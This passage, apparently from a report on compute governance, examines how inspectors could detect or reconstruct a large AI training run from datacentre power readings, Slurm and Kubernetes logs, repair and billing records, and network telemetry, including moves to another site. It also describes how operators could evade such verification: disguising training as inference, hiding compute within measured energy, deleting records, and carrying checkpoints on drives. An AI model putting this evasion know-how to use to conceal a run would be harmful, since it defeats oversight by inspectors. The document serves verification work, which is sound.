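| Source | *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
| Readings per second | At least 2 | 10 million | 1 |
| Data | Simulated | One accelerator | Up to eight GPUs in one server |
| Result without disguise | At least 96% of runs detected | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy |
| Hardest disguise | 87% of runs caught within a day | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 43–87% caught |

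Even a good classifier makes too many mistakes for an inspector to rely on isolated results. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-positive rate of about 3%, and each decision used 30 seconds of readings. At that rate, an accelerator running only inference could produce more than 80 false alarms a day. An inspector should therefore look for a pattern that lasts for days and appears on thousands of accelerators at once.

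### Who stores measurements this fast?

All three methods could analyze old data as easily as new data, but a utility's usual 15-minute readings would be useless for any of them. Averaging over an interval of τ seconds multiplies an oscillation of frequency f by:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

If a training run takes one step per second and each stored reading is a 900-second average, the power swing within each step shrinks to at most about 1/2,800 of its original size. A 5 MW swing would appear as less than 2 kW. Each reading would also cover about 900 steps, but an inspector needs at least two readings per step to recover the rhythm, so no later processing can restore it.

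Several ordinary systems take faster measurements, although what they store varies. The figures below are typical and individual sites can differ widely.

| System | Usual holder | Typical measurements | Could it show a one-second cadence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phasor measurement unit | Utility or grid operator | 30 to 60 a second, often stored continuously | Yes, if the unit covers the site's supply |
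| Power-quality recorder | Utility or operator | Several a second, but often stored as averages over minutes | Only in detailed recordings of disturbances |
| Substation control system | Utility | One every few seconds | No |
| Accelerator monitoring | Operator | One every few seconds to every minute | Usually not |

Phasor measurement units are probably the best source. They record voltage and current at points on the grid, with precise time stamps, so that engineers can investigate disturbances. Utilities may keep the data for days to years. But these units mostly monitor major substations and transmission lines, and a 28 MW data center may share its line with many other customers.

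Power-quality recorders measure quickly, but many are of limited use because they save fast samples only around a fault, such as a sudden drop in voltage, and ordinary training would not normally trigger them. The recorders that NERC wants at computing sites would have the same limitation. Still, if a grid fault triggered a recorder during the run, even a few minutes of fast samples could contain the cadence.

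A strong rhythm might also appear in recordings from elsewhere on the grid. Krajacic and colleagues studied how a data center's power swings can set off oscillations across the grid, particularly when the swings repeat at close to one of the grid's natural frequencies. Engineers have methods for tracing such oscillations to their source. But a swing of 5 to 11 MW is small for a large grid and would often disappear among other fluctuations.

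Accelerator monitoring covers the right equipment, but operators commonly take readings too infrequently and may keep the detailed ones for only a few weeks. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier only on readings taken about once a second, so it isn't clear how accurate it would be with one every 30 seconds. Less frequent readings could still show that 20,000 accelerators had nearly constant memory use and high power draw for weeks, which would be unusual for a service whose demand rises and falls over its users' day.

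The operator also controls these readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on tamper-resistant hardware and authenticated data, neither of which ordinary monitoring provides. An inspector can at least check that the accelerators' power readings, plus a reasonable allowance for other equipment and cooling, add up to what the utility measured. Rahman and Tajdari also measured 49 of their workloads at the wall socket. Some disguised jobs in this group used the computer's main processor heavily, and the socket meter recorded the extra power, but the GPU readings did not.

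Storage space is a significant obstacle only for the fastest measurements. The table shows how much uncompressed data the example run would produce over 60 days, at four bytes per reading.

| Measurement | Data over 60 days |
|---|---|
| One facility power meter, 2 readings a second | About 41 MB |
| Nine readings from every accelerator, once a second | About 3.7 TB |
| A current probe on every accelerator, 10 million readings a second | About 4 million TB |

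All the accelerators' readings together would fit on one large disk, and the power meter's would take up less space than a short video. No operator would store the output of 20,000 fast probes, so Gargiulo and Kulp's method is realistic only for live monitoring or for samples deliberately saved at the time.

Even fast readings can lack the cadence for innocent reasons. Equipment like EasyRider uses capacitors and batteries to protect the grid from sudden swings, so a training run behind it looks like a gradually changing load in the utility's data. A missing cadence there is therefore weak evidence that no training took place. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* suggests measuring the power flowing in and out of the storage equipment, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the battery system kept a detailed enough log, an inspector could look for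 the cadence in it.

### Do the largest runs fit the search band?

The tracker searches for steps that last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but the largest runs can take much longer over each step. A common rule of thumb puts training at six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Suppose the example run processes 16 million tokens in each step and uses all of its trillion parameters for every token:

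6 × 10¹² parameters × 16 × 10⁶ tokens = 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step

At the run's useful speed of 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, each step takes 12 seconds, so steps repeat at about 0.08 Hz, well below the lower limit of 0.3 Hz.

Measurements from real clusters suggest that such slow cadences are not unusual. Krajacic and colleagues cite swings every 1 to 20 seconds (0.05 to 1 Hz) in large training jobs. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites production jobs on Nvidia H100s with swings one second to a few tens of seconds apart. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which shortens the step. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters, a step with the same number of tokens would take 1.2 seconds and fall inside the band.

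*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* acknowledges that it did not test runs outside the band, but says an inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. It also argues that slowing the cadence on purpose would make training less efficient, because each step would have to process more tokens and, beyond a certain point, larger steps teach the model less per token. This argument is reasonable for deliberate disguise, but it doesn't apply to runs that have long steps for ordinary engineering reasons.

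An inspector with stored data should be able to use longer frames. A 16-second frame contains 16 steps if each step takes one second, but only one and a third of the example run's 12-second steps. To contain 16 of those steps, a frame would have to last 192 seconds, and 36 overlapping frames would cover about an hour. A 60-day run lasts 1,440 hours.

Detecting a slower cadence also requires less frequent readings. If the tracker's requirements scale with step length, one reading every six seconds would be enough for a 12-second cadence. Some substation control systems and accelerator monitoring tools record that often, so ordinary records might reveal a very large run more easily than a smaller one with shorter steps. Nobody has tested this. At low frequencies, slower changes in cooling and user demand might also resemble a cadence or conceal one.

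Long steps may also contain faster rhythms. Krajacic and colleagues mention fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz within the computing phase, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) attributes oscillations lasting from milliseconds to seconds to slow machines, gaps in the flow of work and waits for communication. An inspector with phasor data could search for some of these. But they depend heavily on how the developer has divided up the work, and they have not yet been tested in the way the step cadence has.

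### Work that resembles training

A regular rhythm shows that many machines were working in step, but not necessarily that they were training a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* ran classifiers on five simulated workloads that resembled training but produced no trained model. These included a non-AI calculation with a repeating cycle, a power controller that switched back and forth, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Every classifier labeled at least 97% of the traces from each of these five workloads as training. Faster sampling would not fully solve the problem, because a program could do all the work of a training step and then discard the result.

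Some ordinary work could cause the same confusion. A developer that evaluates a model on a large set of questions may run the same forward passes on many servers at the same time. Weather and physics simulations, like training, often alternate between calculation and communication. The hardware can add a rhythm too. The researchers found one at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz in measurements from a single A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, and traced it to the chip's power management. They expect this to matter less in a large cluster, where the chips' controllers are not synchronized. Across N chips, the combined controller rhythm should grow roughly with √N, while a synchronized training rhythm grows with N. With 20,000 accelerators, the ratio of the training rhythm to the controller rhythm would be about 140 times what it is on a single chip.

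An inspector can check innocent explanations against other evidence. A weather service should have forecasts from the period, and an evaluation should have produced results. The size and duration of the work also help, since few evaluations would occupy 20,000 accelerators for two months. Permitted training is harder to rule out, because small runs and fine-tuning also have a regular cadence.

Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference because the model first generates many attempts at a task, which is itself inference. A grading program or another model then scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful ones more likely. If the same accelerators alternate between generating and training, their power draw may follow a slow cycle of minutes or longer, with a training cadence during only part of it. If separate groups of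 accelerators generate and train at the same time, most of the site may look like an inference service.

None of the three experiments included a large reinforcement-learning run. The closest evidence comes from Rahman and Tajdari, who disguised training by mixing it with inference. Their classifier recognized only 52 to 60% of these mixtures as training when it was built without examples of disguised workloads, but 87 to 100% when it was built with examples of other disguises. These were small jobs, so the results show only that mixed work can be detected in some cases. An agreement would also have to state whether the inference in reinforcement learning counts toward a limit on training. If it does, an inspector who measured only the periods with a training cadence would underestimate the size of the run.

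### Can the same measurements show how much training took place?

An inspector who knows the hardware can use power readings to make a fair estimate of the FLOP used in an ordinary training job. In small tests on two older GPUs, the estimates were typically within about 10 to 15% of the true figure, but deliberate changes to the job made some of them much less accurate.

An operator who mixes hidden work with declared work is harder to deal with. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, who also developed the cadence tracker, calculated how much undeclared computing could fit within a site's measured energy. They divide the energy into three parts:

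E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E₀

C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy that each kind of operation uses, and E₀ is overhead such as idle power and cooling. The inspector knows the total energy and the number of declared operations but has only a range for the rest. Energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. For 16-bit arithmetic on an A100, energy per operation varied by a factor of two with the format unchanged. If the declared work used less energy than the inspector had to allow for, the operator could use the difference for hidden operations.

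In a demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of an A100's capacity over the measured period. Their theoretical upper limit was 116%. It exceeds 100% because they express capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit ones. The example cluster could perform about 10²⁶ operations at peak speed in 60 days, so 41% would be roughly 4.3 × 10²⁵, slightly more than the whole example run. That comparison probably overstates the danger, because the demonstration used 8-bit arithmetic, which the researchers consider unsuitable for training a leading model from scratch. For hidden 16-bit work, the upper limit is 66%.

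The limit falls to about 6% if the inspector can re-run the declared work, knows the chips' clock speed during the original run, and can make strong assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead. The inspector may be able to re-run the work long afterward if the operator has kept the program and its inputs. But there is no reliable method yet for observing clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues found that re-running the work barely improves the estimate without it.

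Stored cadence data could refine an energy-based estimate by showing when training took place. If an inspector found a steady rhythm on 50 of the 60 days, and job records or hardware counts showed that all 20,000 accelerators were part of the same run, about 33.6 GWh of the example's 40.3 GWh would have been used during training periods. The cadence alone could not show how many accelerators took part, because a small power swing in every accelerator can look the same at the meter as a large swing in only some of them.

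## What do job-scheduler and cluster-management records show?

The scheduler normally records how many accelerators a run used, who used them and when. No other ordinary record shows a run's size, timing and owner so directly, but an operator that wants to hide a run usually controls this record. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describes a reference layout for supercomputers that has influenced AI data centers. The layout puts the scheduler, auditing and monitoring in a single management zone, so a small group of administrators may be able to read and change most of these records.

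### One job in the accounting database

Slurm is an open-source scheduler that many supercomputers and AI clusters use. A user submits a job by specifying the program to run and the number of servers it needs. Slurm waits until enough servers are free, starts the program on all of them, and stores a record of the job in its accounting database if the site has set one up. The *sacct* manual page from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, lists more than 100 fields that a record can contain. The table shows the fields most useful to an inspector, assuming that the example run used servers with eight accelerators each.

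| Field | What it records | In the example run |
|---|---|---|
| User, Account | Who ran the job, and under which account | The same user or account throughout |
| AllocNodes, NodeList | How many servers the job had, and their names | 2,500 servers |
| Submit, Start, End | Dates and times | One job after another for 60 days |
| State, FailedNode | How the job ended, and which server's failure ended it | Many hardware failures, then a deliberate stop |
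| Restarts | How often Slurm restarted the job | Possibly hundreds in total |
| SubmitLine, WorkDir | The full command and the directory it used | Often the name of the training program and the location of its files |
| ConsumedEnergy | Energy used, if the site measures it | Up to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ joules (33.6 GWh) without cooling |

The energy field is accurate only if the job had its servers to itself, as a large training run normally does.

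A run of this length rarely appears as a single record. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters that limit each job to seven days. Under that limit, the example run would need at least nine jobs, and hardware failures would split it further. When a failed health check stops a job, Meta's system puts it back in the queue under the same job number.

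Slurm keeps a separate record of each attempt to run a job. By default, though, the command that reads the database shows only the latest attempt and searches only from midnight onward. The user has to request duplicates and specify other dates to see the rest. An inspector should therefore ask for a copy of the whole database, not a printed list of jobs.

The inspector can usually join these records into one run, because they share an account, a command, a directory and nearly all their servers. To calculate the run's chip-hours, the inspector multiplies the number of accelerators in each record by its duration and adds up the results. The example's total would be slightly below 28.8 million, because the servers aren't assigned to any job while the next attempt waits in the queue. The inspector can compare this total with the electricity records and ask the operator to explain any large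 shortfall.

The database can also show how the run stopped. If somebody cancelled the job, its state is CANCELLED, sometimes with the ID of the user who cancelled it. If somebody suspended it, Slurm records how long the suspension lasted. A training program can also save a checkpoint and exit normally, which makes the job look as though it had finished. The stop would still stand out if the run had restarted promptly after every failure for 60 days.

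The database is weaker evidence that the work was training. Slurm does not record what a program computes, and users choose their own job names. Job size helps a little, since jobs with 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of jobs on Meta's clusters, although they used 12% of the GPU resources. But a climate simulation can also occupy thousands of machines for weeks.

The script that launched the job may reveal much more, because it often names the training software, the data and the model's settings. Slurm stores these scripts only if the site has turned that option on. According to *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, a post on Slurm's mailing list, Slurm had no settings to delete stored scripts before version 26.05, so they accumulated without limit. Sites that use the option may therefore have several years of scripts.

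### Containers, monitoring, management controllers and logins

Many AI clusters use Kubernetes, either instead of Slurm or alongside it. Kubernetes manages containers, which package a program with the software it needs. It records events when a container starts, fails or moves to a machine, and can also keep an audit log of requests to the cluster's control software. The audit log is more useful than events for establishing ownership because it can show who made each request, when, and from where (Kubernetes, *Auditing*). For the example run, the log might contain a request from one account to start 2,500 containers, followed by requests for replacements after failures.

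Monitoring databases store telemetry from servers and accelerators. A common one, Prometheus, uses one or two bytes per reading on average, according to Prometheus' *Storage*, but by default it deletes readings after about two weeks.

Each server usually also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and troubleshoot the server remotely. The controller has its own network connection and keeps working when the server's main processors are off. Its event log survives restarts and typically records power cycles, overheating and failed memory, fans or power supplies. The log does not show which job was running, but if the operator shut down all 2,500 servers after pausing the run, each server's log could contain the shutdown. The controllers' clocks may disagree by minutes or more, so the inspector may have to align the logs using a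 known event, such as a power failure.

Login records can connect an account to a person. Slurm's user field may name only an account that a team shares, but the login servers record who connected, when, and from which address. Many companies also check passwords through an outside identity service, which has its own sign-in log but may keep entries for only a few weeks or months.

Retention settings largely determine how much of this an inspector will find. The table's defaults for Slurm, Kubernetes and Prometheus come from their documentation, including SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* and Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver*. The last two rows give typical values, which vary between systems.

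| Record | Default retention | What remains 30 days after the example run's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm job records | No limit | All 60 days |
| Kubernetes events | 1 hour | Nothing |
| Kubernetes audit log | Off until the operator turns it on | Nothing |
| Prometheus readings | 15 days | Nothing |
| Linux login logs | 1 to 2 months | At most the last month of the run |
| Management controller logs | Until the log is full | Varies by server |

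Operators often change how long Slurm keeps job records. The configuration in *Archiving DB data triggers* (Caubet Serrabou, 2023), for example, archives job records and removes them from the main database after five years (1,825 days). A site that deletes job records sooner may still have each account's total usage, because Slurm stores the totals separately and can keep them longer.

The security benchmark in Tenable's *CIS Kubernetes v1.9.0 Level 1 Master* recommends keeping Kubernetes audit logs for at least 30 days. An operator that kept them for exactly 30 days would have almost none left from the run when the inspector in the table arrived.

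Customers of Amazon's cloud, AWS, have to turn on the export of Kubernetes control logs, according to AWS's *logging*. AWS then keeps the exported logs indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. Its managed version of Slurm also sets no time limit on records by default, but they last only as long as the cluster exists, according to AWS's *defaultPurgeTimeInDays*, so they may disappear if the customer closes the cluster after a run.

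Readings missing from a monitoring database may still be in an archive, so the inspector should ask about that too. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability*, part of a reference design for AI clouds, describes fast storage that holds data for one or two weeks and a cheaper archive that holds it for months to years. The design also links readings to individual customers, which could help show whose run it was.

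### What researchers have reconstructed from cluster logs

Researchers have used stored logs to work out in detail what clusters did months earlier. They usually worked for the operator or had its cooperation, and nobody was trying to mislead them, so an inspector's task would probably be harder.

Kokolis and colleagues analyzed 11 months of scheduler and health-check records from two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 A100 GPUs. The records covered 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. The example run would use about a fifth as many GPU-hours, even if it appeared in the records as only a few hundred jobs. An inspector who sorted the jobs by GPU-hours and grouped them by account would probably find it quickly.

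A scheduler's chip-hours can overstate the amount of training, because Slurm counts an accelerator as in use as soon as it is assigned to a job. Kokolis and colleagues could not reliably measure how much time jobs lost to restarts, saving checkpoints and repeating work since the last checkpoint. Li, Samsi and colleagues found in *Interpretable Analysis of Production GPU Clusters Monitoring Data via Association Rule Mining* that a significant number of jobs that requested GPUs never used them.

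Li and colleagues studied logs from MIT's SuperCloud, Alibaba and Microsoft. Their method counts how often features of a job occur together, such as a particular user and a failure, and picks out combinations that are much more common than chance would predict. This helps explain why jobs fail or waste resources, but it would be a poor way to find a hidden run, because it ignores any combination that occurs in fewer than 5% of jobs, and one enormous run may produce very few records.

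At least one operator has stored GPU power readings for months at a rate that would let an inspector track the step cadence, though on a small cluster. The SuperCloud data covers 98,000 jobs by 310 users on 450 GPUs over eight months, with ten power readings a second, and the cadence tracker needs only two. Microsoft's logs record processor and GPU utilization only once a minute, which is too infrequent to track steps that last seconds.

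ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, collects monitoring data every second. *Minder*, by Deng, Shi and colleagues, describes a system that uses this data to find faulty machines in training jobs with up to thousands of machines. Training divides the work evenly, so the machines in a job normally have very similar readings, and a faulty one stands out. About 90% of the machines the system flagged were faulty.

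An inspector might be able to use the same similarity to work out which machines belonged to one job, even if the scheduler's database was missing, though Deng and colleagues did not test this. Some inference services spread requests evenly across their machines, so similar readings alone would not prove that the machines were training a model together.

The job's own output can be more specific. Training programs often use NCCL, an NVIDIA software library, to exchange data between GPUs. According to *When Log Parsing Removes What Matters* (2026), its logs record the start of a connection between a group of GPUs, the progress of their exchanges and the shutdown. Slurm records the name pattern of a job's output files, so the inspector may know where to look for any such logs.

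### Failures, repairs and returned parts

Large training runs fail often enough for the failures themselves to be useful evidence. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate, the example run would have:

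419 × (20,000 ÷ 16,384) × (60 ÷ 54) ≈ 570 unexpected interruptions

That is nine or ten a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, which also works out at nearly ten a day for 20,000 GPUs. Deng and colleagues give a lower average of two faults a day, but many of the jobs they studied were much smaller. The scheduler may record fewer interruptions than occurred, because some training software can replace a failed server without ending the job.

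Despite these interruptions, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. If the example run did equally well, the scheduler's chip-hours would overstate its training time by at most about 10%.

Failures can also help distinguish training from inference. When an accelerator fails in an inference service, the failure normally affects only the group of machines using it. In training, the other machines wait for the failed one, and after several minutes the whole job may stop. If 2,500 servers stopped together several times a day and restarted as nearly the same group, they were probably running one synchronized job, though it could have been a large scientific simulation rather than training.

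A hardware failure often leads to a repair, which produces its own records. On Meta's clusters, health checks run every five minutes, and a server that fails one stays out of service until it passes. A technician may open a repair ticket, replace the part, return the old one to the manufacturer under warranty and order a spare. The ticket would usually contain the server's name and the part's serial number. An inspector could use the ticket to match a failed server in Slurm to a particular accelerator, and then to the manufacturer's record of the return. Slurm also records when servers were out of service and, by default, never deletes those records.

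Many failures don't require a new part. Hardware inside the machine caused 55.8% of the faults that Deng and colleagues studied, and most of those were memory errors, which a restart or reset can often clear. At Meta's rate, about 440 of the example's 570 interruptions would be related to hardware, but they would probably lead to far fewer returns.

Manufacturers, repair contractors and shipping companies have their own copies of some of these records. A return record can show that a site had a particular accelerator and roughly when it failed, but not what it was computing, since accelerators fail during inference as well as training. The dates may be imprecise because operators keep spare parts on site and send failed ones back in batches. An operator with secrets to protect may prefer to destroy failed parts rather than return them.

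Returns of failed accelerators to the manufacturer are more useful as evidence in bulk than individually. If an operator claimed that 20,000 accelerators had been idle for two months, but the manufacturer received far more failed ones than usual soon afterward, an inspector would have good reason to doubt the claim.

### Rented machines and billing records

A company that rents out accelerators has to know which customer to bill, so it should have a contract, usage records, invoices and payment records. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the example run would cost $72 million. A payment that large would also appear in the customer's accounts and in bank records. Tax and accounting laws commonly require companies to keep such documents for several years, much longer than most technical logs last.

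Billing records are better evidence of who had the accelerators than of how they were used. A customer who reserves 20,000 accelerators for a year usually pays for them whether or not it uses them, so the invoice may not show when the run started or stopped. The name on the contract may also belong to a reseller or a shell company, so the inspector would then need payment and login records to find the real user.

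When servers are rented, the customer and the data center's operator often hold different technical records. A customer who rents whole servers may install its own scheduler and control the job database. The operator still has the billing records, repair tickets and usually the management controllers. If only the customer broke the agreement, the operator has little reason to alter its records, so the inspector can use them to check the customer's account. The operator's records are much less independent if the two companies have the same owner or agreed to hide the run.

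An operator that trains its own models on its own machines has no customer to bill. It may charge its departments for accelerator time, but those charges probably come from the same scheduler database. The operator then holds nearly all the management records, except those held by manufacturers, contractors and outside identity services.

The scheduler's database is therefore much stronger evidence of a violation than of compliance. A record of the example run is strong evidence that it happened, because an operator has no obvious reason to invent a run that breaks the agreement. If there is no record, the run may never have happened, or an administrator may have deleted the entries. The inspector can judge which is more likely by checking the database against the electricity bills, the management controllers' logs and the manufacturers' return records.

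## What does the network record, and what does moving a run add?

An AI cluster has an internal network, or fabric, that carries data between accelerators, and separate links to the outside world. Switches and network cards keep their own records, so some evidence of a run can survive even if an administrator deletes its entries from the scheduler's database. Fabric records can show that thousands of accelerators exchanged data for weeks. The outside links reveal less, because a run can move to another site after a single transfer that looks much like any other. An inspector who suspects a move will usually learn more by comparing the two sites.

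### Counters, flow records and fabric telemetry

Every port on the network counts the traffic that passes through it. For InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, NVIDIA's *Supported Port Counters and Events* lists counters for the data and packets a port sends and receives, several kinds of errors, and the time a port had data waiting but could not send it. The data counters use units of four bytes, according to Arch Linux's *perfquery(8)*, the manual for a standard tool that reads them, so an inspector has to multiply the reading by four to get bytes.

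A port counter is a running total without dates. It may show that 13 petabytes (PB, a thousand terabytes) left a port since the counter was last at zero, but not when the data left or which job sent it. Administrators can reset the counters, restarting the equipment usually resets them too, and replacing a network card removes its total. The older 32-bit data counter also stops at about 17 GB. The example run would pass that within a single training step, so the inspector needs the 64-bit counter.

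Flow records show which machines communicated. Each record describes one stream of data between two addresses. In Cisco's Nexus Dashboard, a program for managing data-center networks, a record includes the two addresses, the protocol, a time stamp and the delay (Cisco, 2025). Flow records come mainly from Ethernet networks, since InfiniBand switches generally don't produce them.

Fabric-management software reads the counters at regular intervals and stores the results. In the documentation's examples, UFM Telemetry, NVIDIA's tool for InfiniBand, reads them every one to five minutes. Each reading gives the bytes that passed through a port during that interval, according to NVIDIA's *High-Frequency (Primary) Telemetry Fields*, so an inspector can add up the stored readings even if somebody has since reset the live counter. The inspector should ask for the stored files, because the tool's live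 interface provides only the latest reading.

| Record | Default retention | What remains 30 days after the example run's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Live port counter | Until a reset or restart | A total without dates |
| UFM Telemetry readings (InfiniBand) | 100 days | All 60 days |
| NetQ flow analysis (Ethernet) | 40 days | The last 10 days of the run |
| Cisco interface statistics | 30 days | At most the last day |
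| Cisco flow records | 7 days | Nothing |

Operators can change how long UFM Telemetry keeps data. They could not do this in an earlier version of NetQ, NVIDIA's tool for Ethernet, according to NVIDIA's *Data Retention*. Cisco probably keeps flow records so briefly because they take up a lot of space. It puts typical flow data at about 1.2 TB a day, compared with 600 MB for one switch's ordinary telemetry. Cisco's software can export flow records to separate storage, and the archive in NVIDIA's reference design could hold network telemetry for months or years. The operator controls all these copies.

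### How much data synchronization moves

Suppose 128 accelerators share one copy of the example's trillion-parameter model, so each holds about 7.8 billion parameters. The 20,000 accelerators then hold about 156 copies. In every step, the accelerators that hold the same part of the model combine their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. At two bytes per gradient, each accelerator has 15.6 GB to combine with the others.

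A common method is ring all-reduce, which divides the gradients into pieces and passes them around a ring of N accelerators. Each accelerator adds its own values to the piece it receives and sends the result on. Once every piece contains the full sum, the pieces go around again so that everyone has all of them. Each link carries 2(N − 1)/N times the data, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. For the example run, with its 12-second steps:

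2 × (155 ÷ 156) × 15.6 GB ≈ 31 GB per accelerator per step

31 GB × 432,000 steps ≈ 13 PB per accelerator in 60 days

The whole cluster would send about 270 exabytes (270,000 PB). Yet each accelerator would average only 2.6 GB per second, around 5% of a 400 Gbit/s port's capacity, because the traffic comes in bursts. At full speed, the port would send each step's traffic in only 0.6 seconds.

Actual counters would probably show more traffic than this estimate, which includes only gradients. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) describes other traffic that comes from dividing up the model. For instance, when different accelerators hold different layers, each group has to pass its results to the next. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports measurements of this from a Japanese cluster with 800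 GPUs. In a training benchmark on 256 of them, transfers between layers took 91% of the communication time, and combining gradients between copies took less than 4%. These figures measure time rather than volume, but they suggest that an inspector shouldn't expect the counters to match the gradient estimate closely.

Konishi and colleagues also published network readings from two production jobs. The busiest port in each reached 19 to 23 GB per second, counting both directions and averaging over a minute. The example's gradients alone would average 5.2 GB per second, measured the same way. The one-minute averages smoothed out short bursts, and the switch counters mixed traffic from every job in that part of the cluster. Only the counters on the servers' network cards could be tied to a job, and only by someone who knew which servers the job had used. In one job, two of the eight ports on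 a server carried less than half as much traffic as the others, so uneven readings do not necessarily mean separate jobs.

Network readings taken every few minutes can't reveal the bursts of traffic in each training step, but they can show that thousands of machines slowed down or stopped together. In an example from NVIDIA, one faulty InfiniBand link slows a training job for six hours. Stored readings would show traffic falling across the cluster while errors rose on a single port.

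Complete stops are even easier to spot. Network switches and cables caused 35 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters*. At the same rate, the network would cause about 48 of the example's 570 interruptions. An inspector could compare the times of link failures with the scheduler's records, or use those times to reconstruct part of the run's timeline if the records were missing.

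### Inference can move just as much data

If each server answers requests alone, inference needs very little communication. An accelerator that produces 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends roughly 21 GB of text in 60 days. The example run's gradients total more than 600,000 times that amount.

This difference can disappear when many machines serve one large model. Some models contain "experts", sections that each process only some of the tokens and may be on different machines. Suppose each token goes to eight experts on other machines in each of 60 layers, with 10 KB sent each way. That is 9.6 MB per token, or 9.6 GB per second for an accelerator processing 1,000 tokens a second. Over 60 days, each accelerator would send about 50 PB, nearly four times the example's gradient traffic.

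Total traffic volume is therefore a poor way to identify training. Scher and Thiergart similarly doubt that traffic within a server or pod can identify it, since training and inference both benefit from dividing work among nearby chips. The number of machines that exchange data is more useful, because an inference group may include dozens or hundreds of accelerators, whereas a training run has to connect all 20,000.

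Flow records would show this most directly. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes training traffic as a few very large flows in periodic bursts, with few connections per machine. The same combinations of flows also recur often. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) found 65,870 instances of overlapping flows in a real training job on 256 GPUs, but only 1,488 distinct patterns.

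With even an hour of flow records, an inspector could follow the large flows from machine to machine. If those flows linked 2,500 servers into one group, the servers were probably working on a single job. Inference would more often produce many separate groups, once the inspector had excluded shared services such as storage. As with the scheduler's records, a single large job could still be a scientific simulation rather than training.

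Where there are no flow records, traffic between sections of the cluster is a rough substitute. Operators usually try to keep each inference group within one section to avoid delays, so inference would not normally explain two months of heavy traffic between all the sections.

### What crosses the outside links in a move

To continue the run elsewhere, the operator needs to move a full checkpoint, which for the example model is about 14 TB. A 100 Gbit/s link carries 12.5 GB per second:

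14 TB ÷ 12.5 GB/s ≈ 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

The second site also needs the training data, unless it already has a copy. The example run processes 6.9 trillion tokens in 60 days, or about 28 TB of text. Image and video datasets can be far larger.

| What crosses the link | Size | Time at 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 14 TB | 19 minutes |
| The text used so far | 28 TB | 37 minutes |
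| A petabyte of images or video | 1 PB | 22 hours |
| Updates between two sites that train together for 60 days | About 4.5 PB each way | About 4 days in total |

Ordinary traffic can easily hide a checkpoint. A 100 Gbit/s link that is 20% busy on average carries 216 TB a day, so the checkpoint would add about 6%. It would stand out more at a site that only served text. On the earlier assumptions, 20,000 accelerators would send only about 7 TB of text a day, although logs, backups and other services would add to this.

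The last row of the table covers two sites training the same model at the same time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet whose participants synchronized only once every 38 minutes. If two sites shared the example run and exchanged a full set of two-byte updates that often, each would send more than 300 times as much data as one checkpoint contains. Compression could reduce this considerably, but the transfers would still have to recur for weeks, whereas moving the run once requires no contact between the sites afterward.

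Someone could move the data to the other site by carrying it on a drive. The storage system that Konishi and colleagues describe uses 30.72 TB drives, so the example checkpoint would fit on one. The outside network links would have no record of the move, and the inspector would have to rely on visitor logs, courier receipts and storage records from the two buildings.

### Matching a stop at one site with a start at another

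The most obvious sign of a move is a large job that stops at one site shortly before a job of similar size starts at another. The utilities at both sites may have records of the change in power, which would be hard for the operator to alter. But large jobs stop for many reasons. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of the GPU time on the cluster that Konishi and colleagues studied. The researchers attribute this to users commonly setting a generous maximum length for a run and ending it once it stops making useful progress.

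The chance of a coincidence depends on how many sites the inspector considers. Suppose that ten sites could have taken over the run and that each starts one very large new job a month. In any three-day period, the expected number of such starts is 10 × 3/30 = 1. If the sites act independently, the probability of at least one is:

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

With only one candidate site, the probability falls to about 10%, which is still too high for timing alone to prove a move. Real sites also may not act independently. A company that closes one building for maintenance may shift permitted work to another, and a customer may change providers when a contract ends.

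An inspector can rule out any job at the second site that started before the first site saved the checkpoint it would have resumed from. The second site must also have had enough accelerators available. At the earlier price of $2.50 per chip-hour, keeping 20,000 of them idle would cost $1.2 million a day. A planned move is more likely if the second site canceled other work just before the job began.

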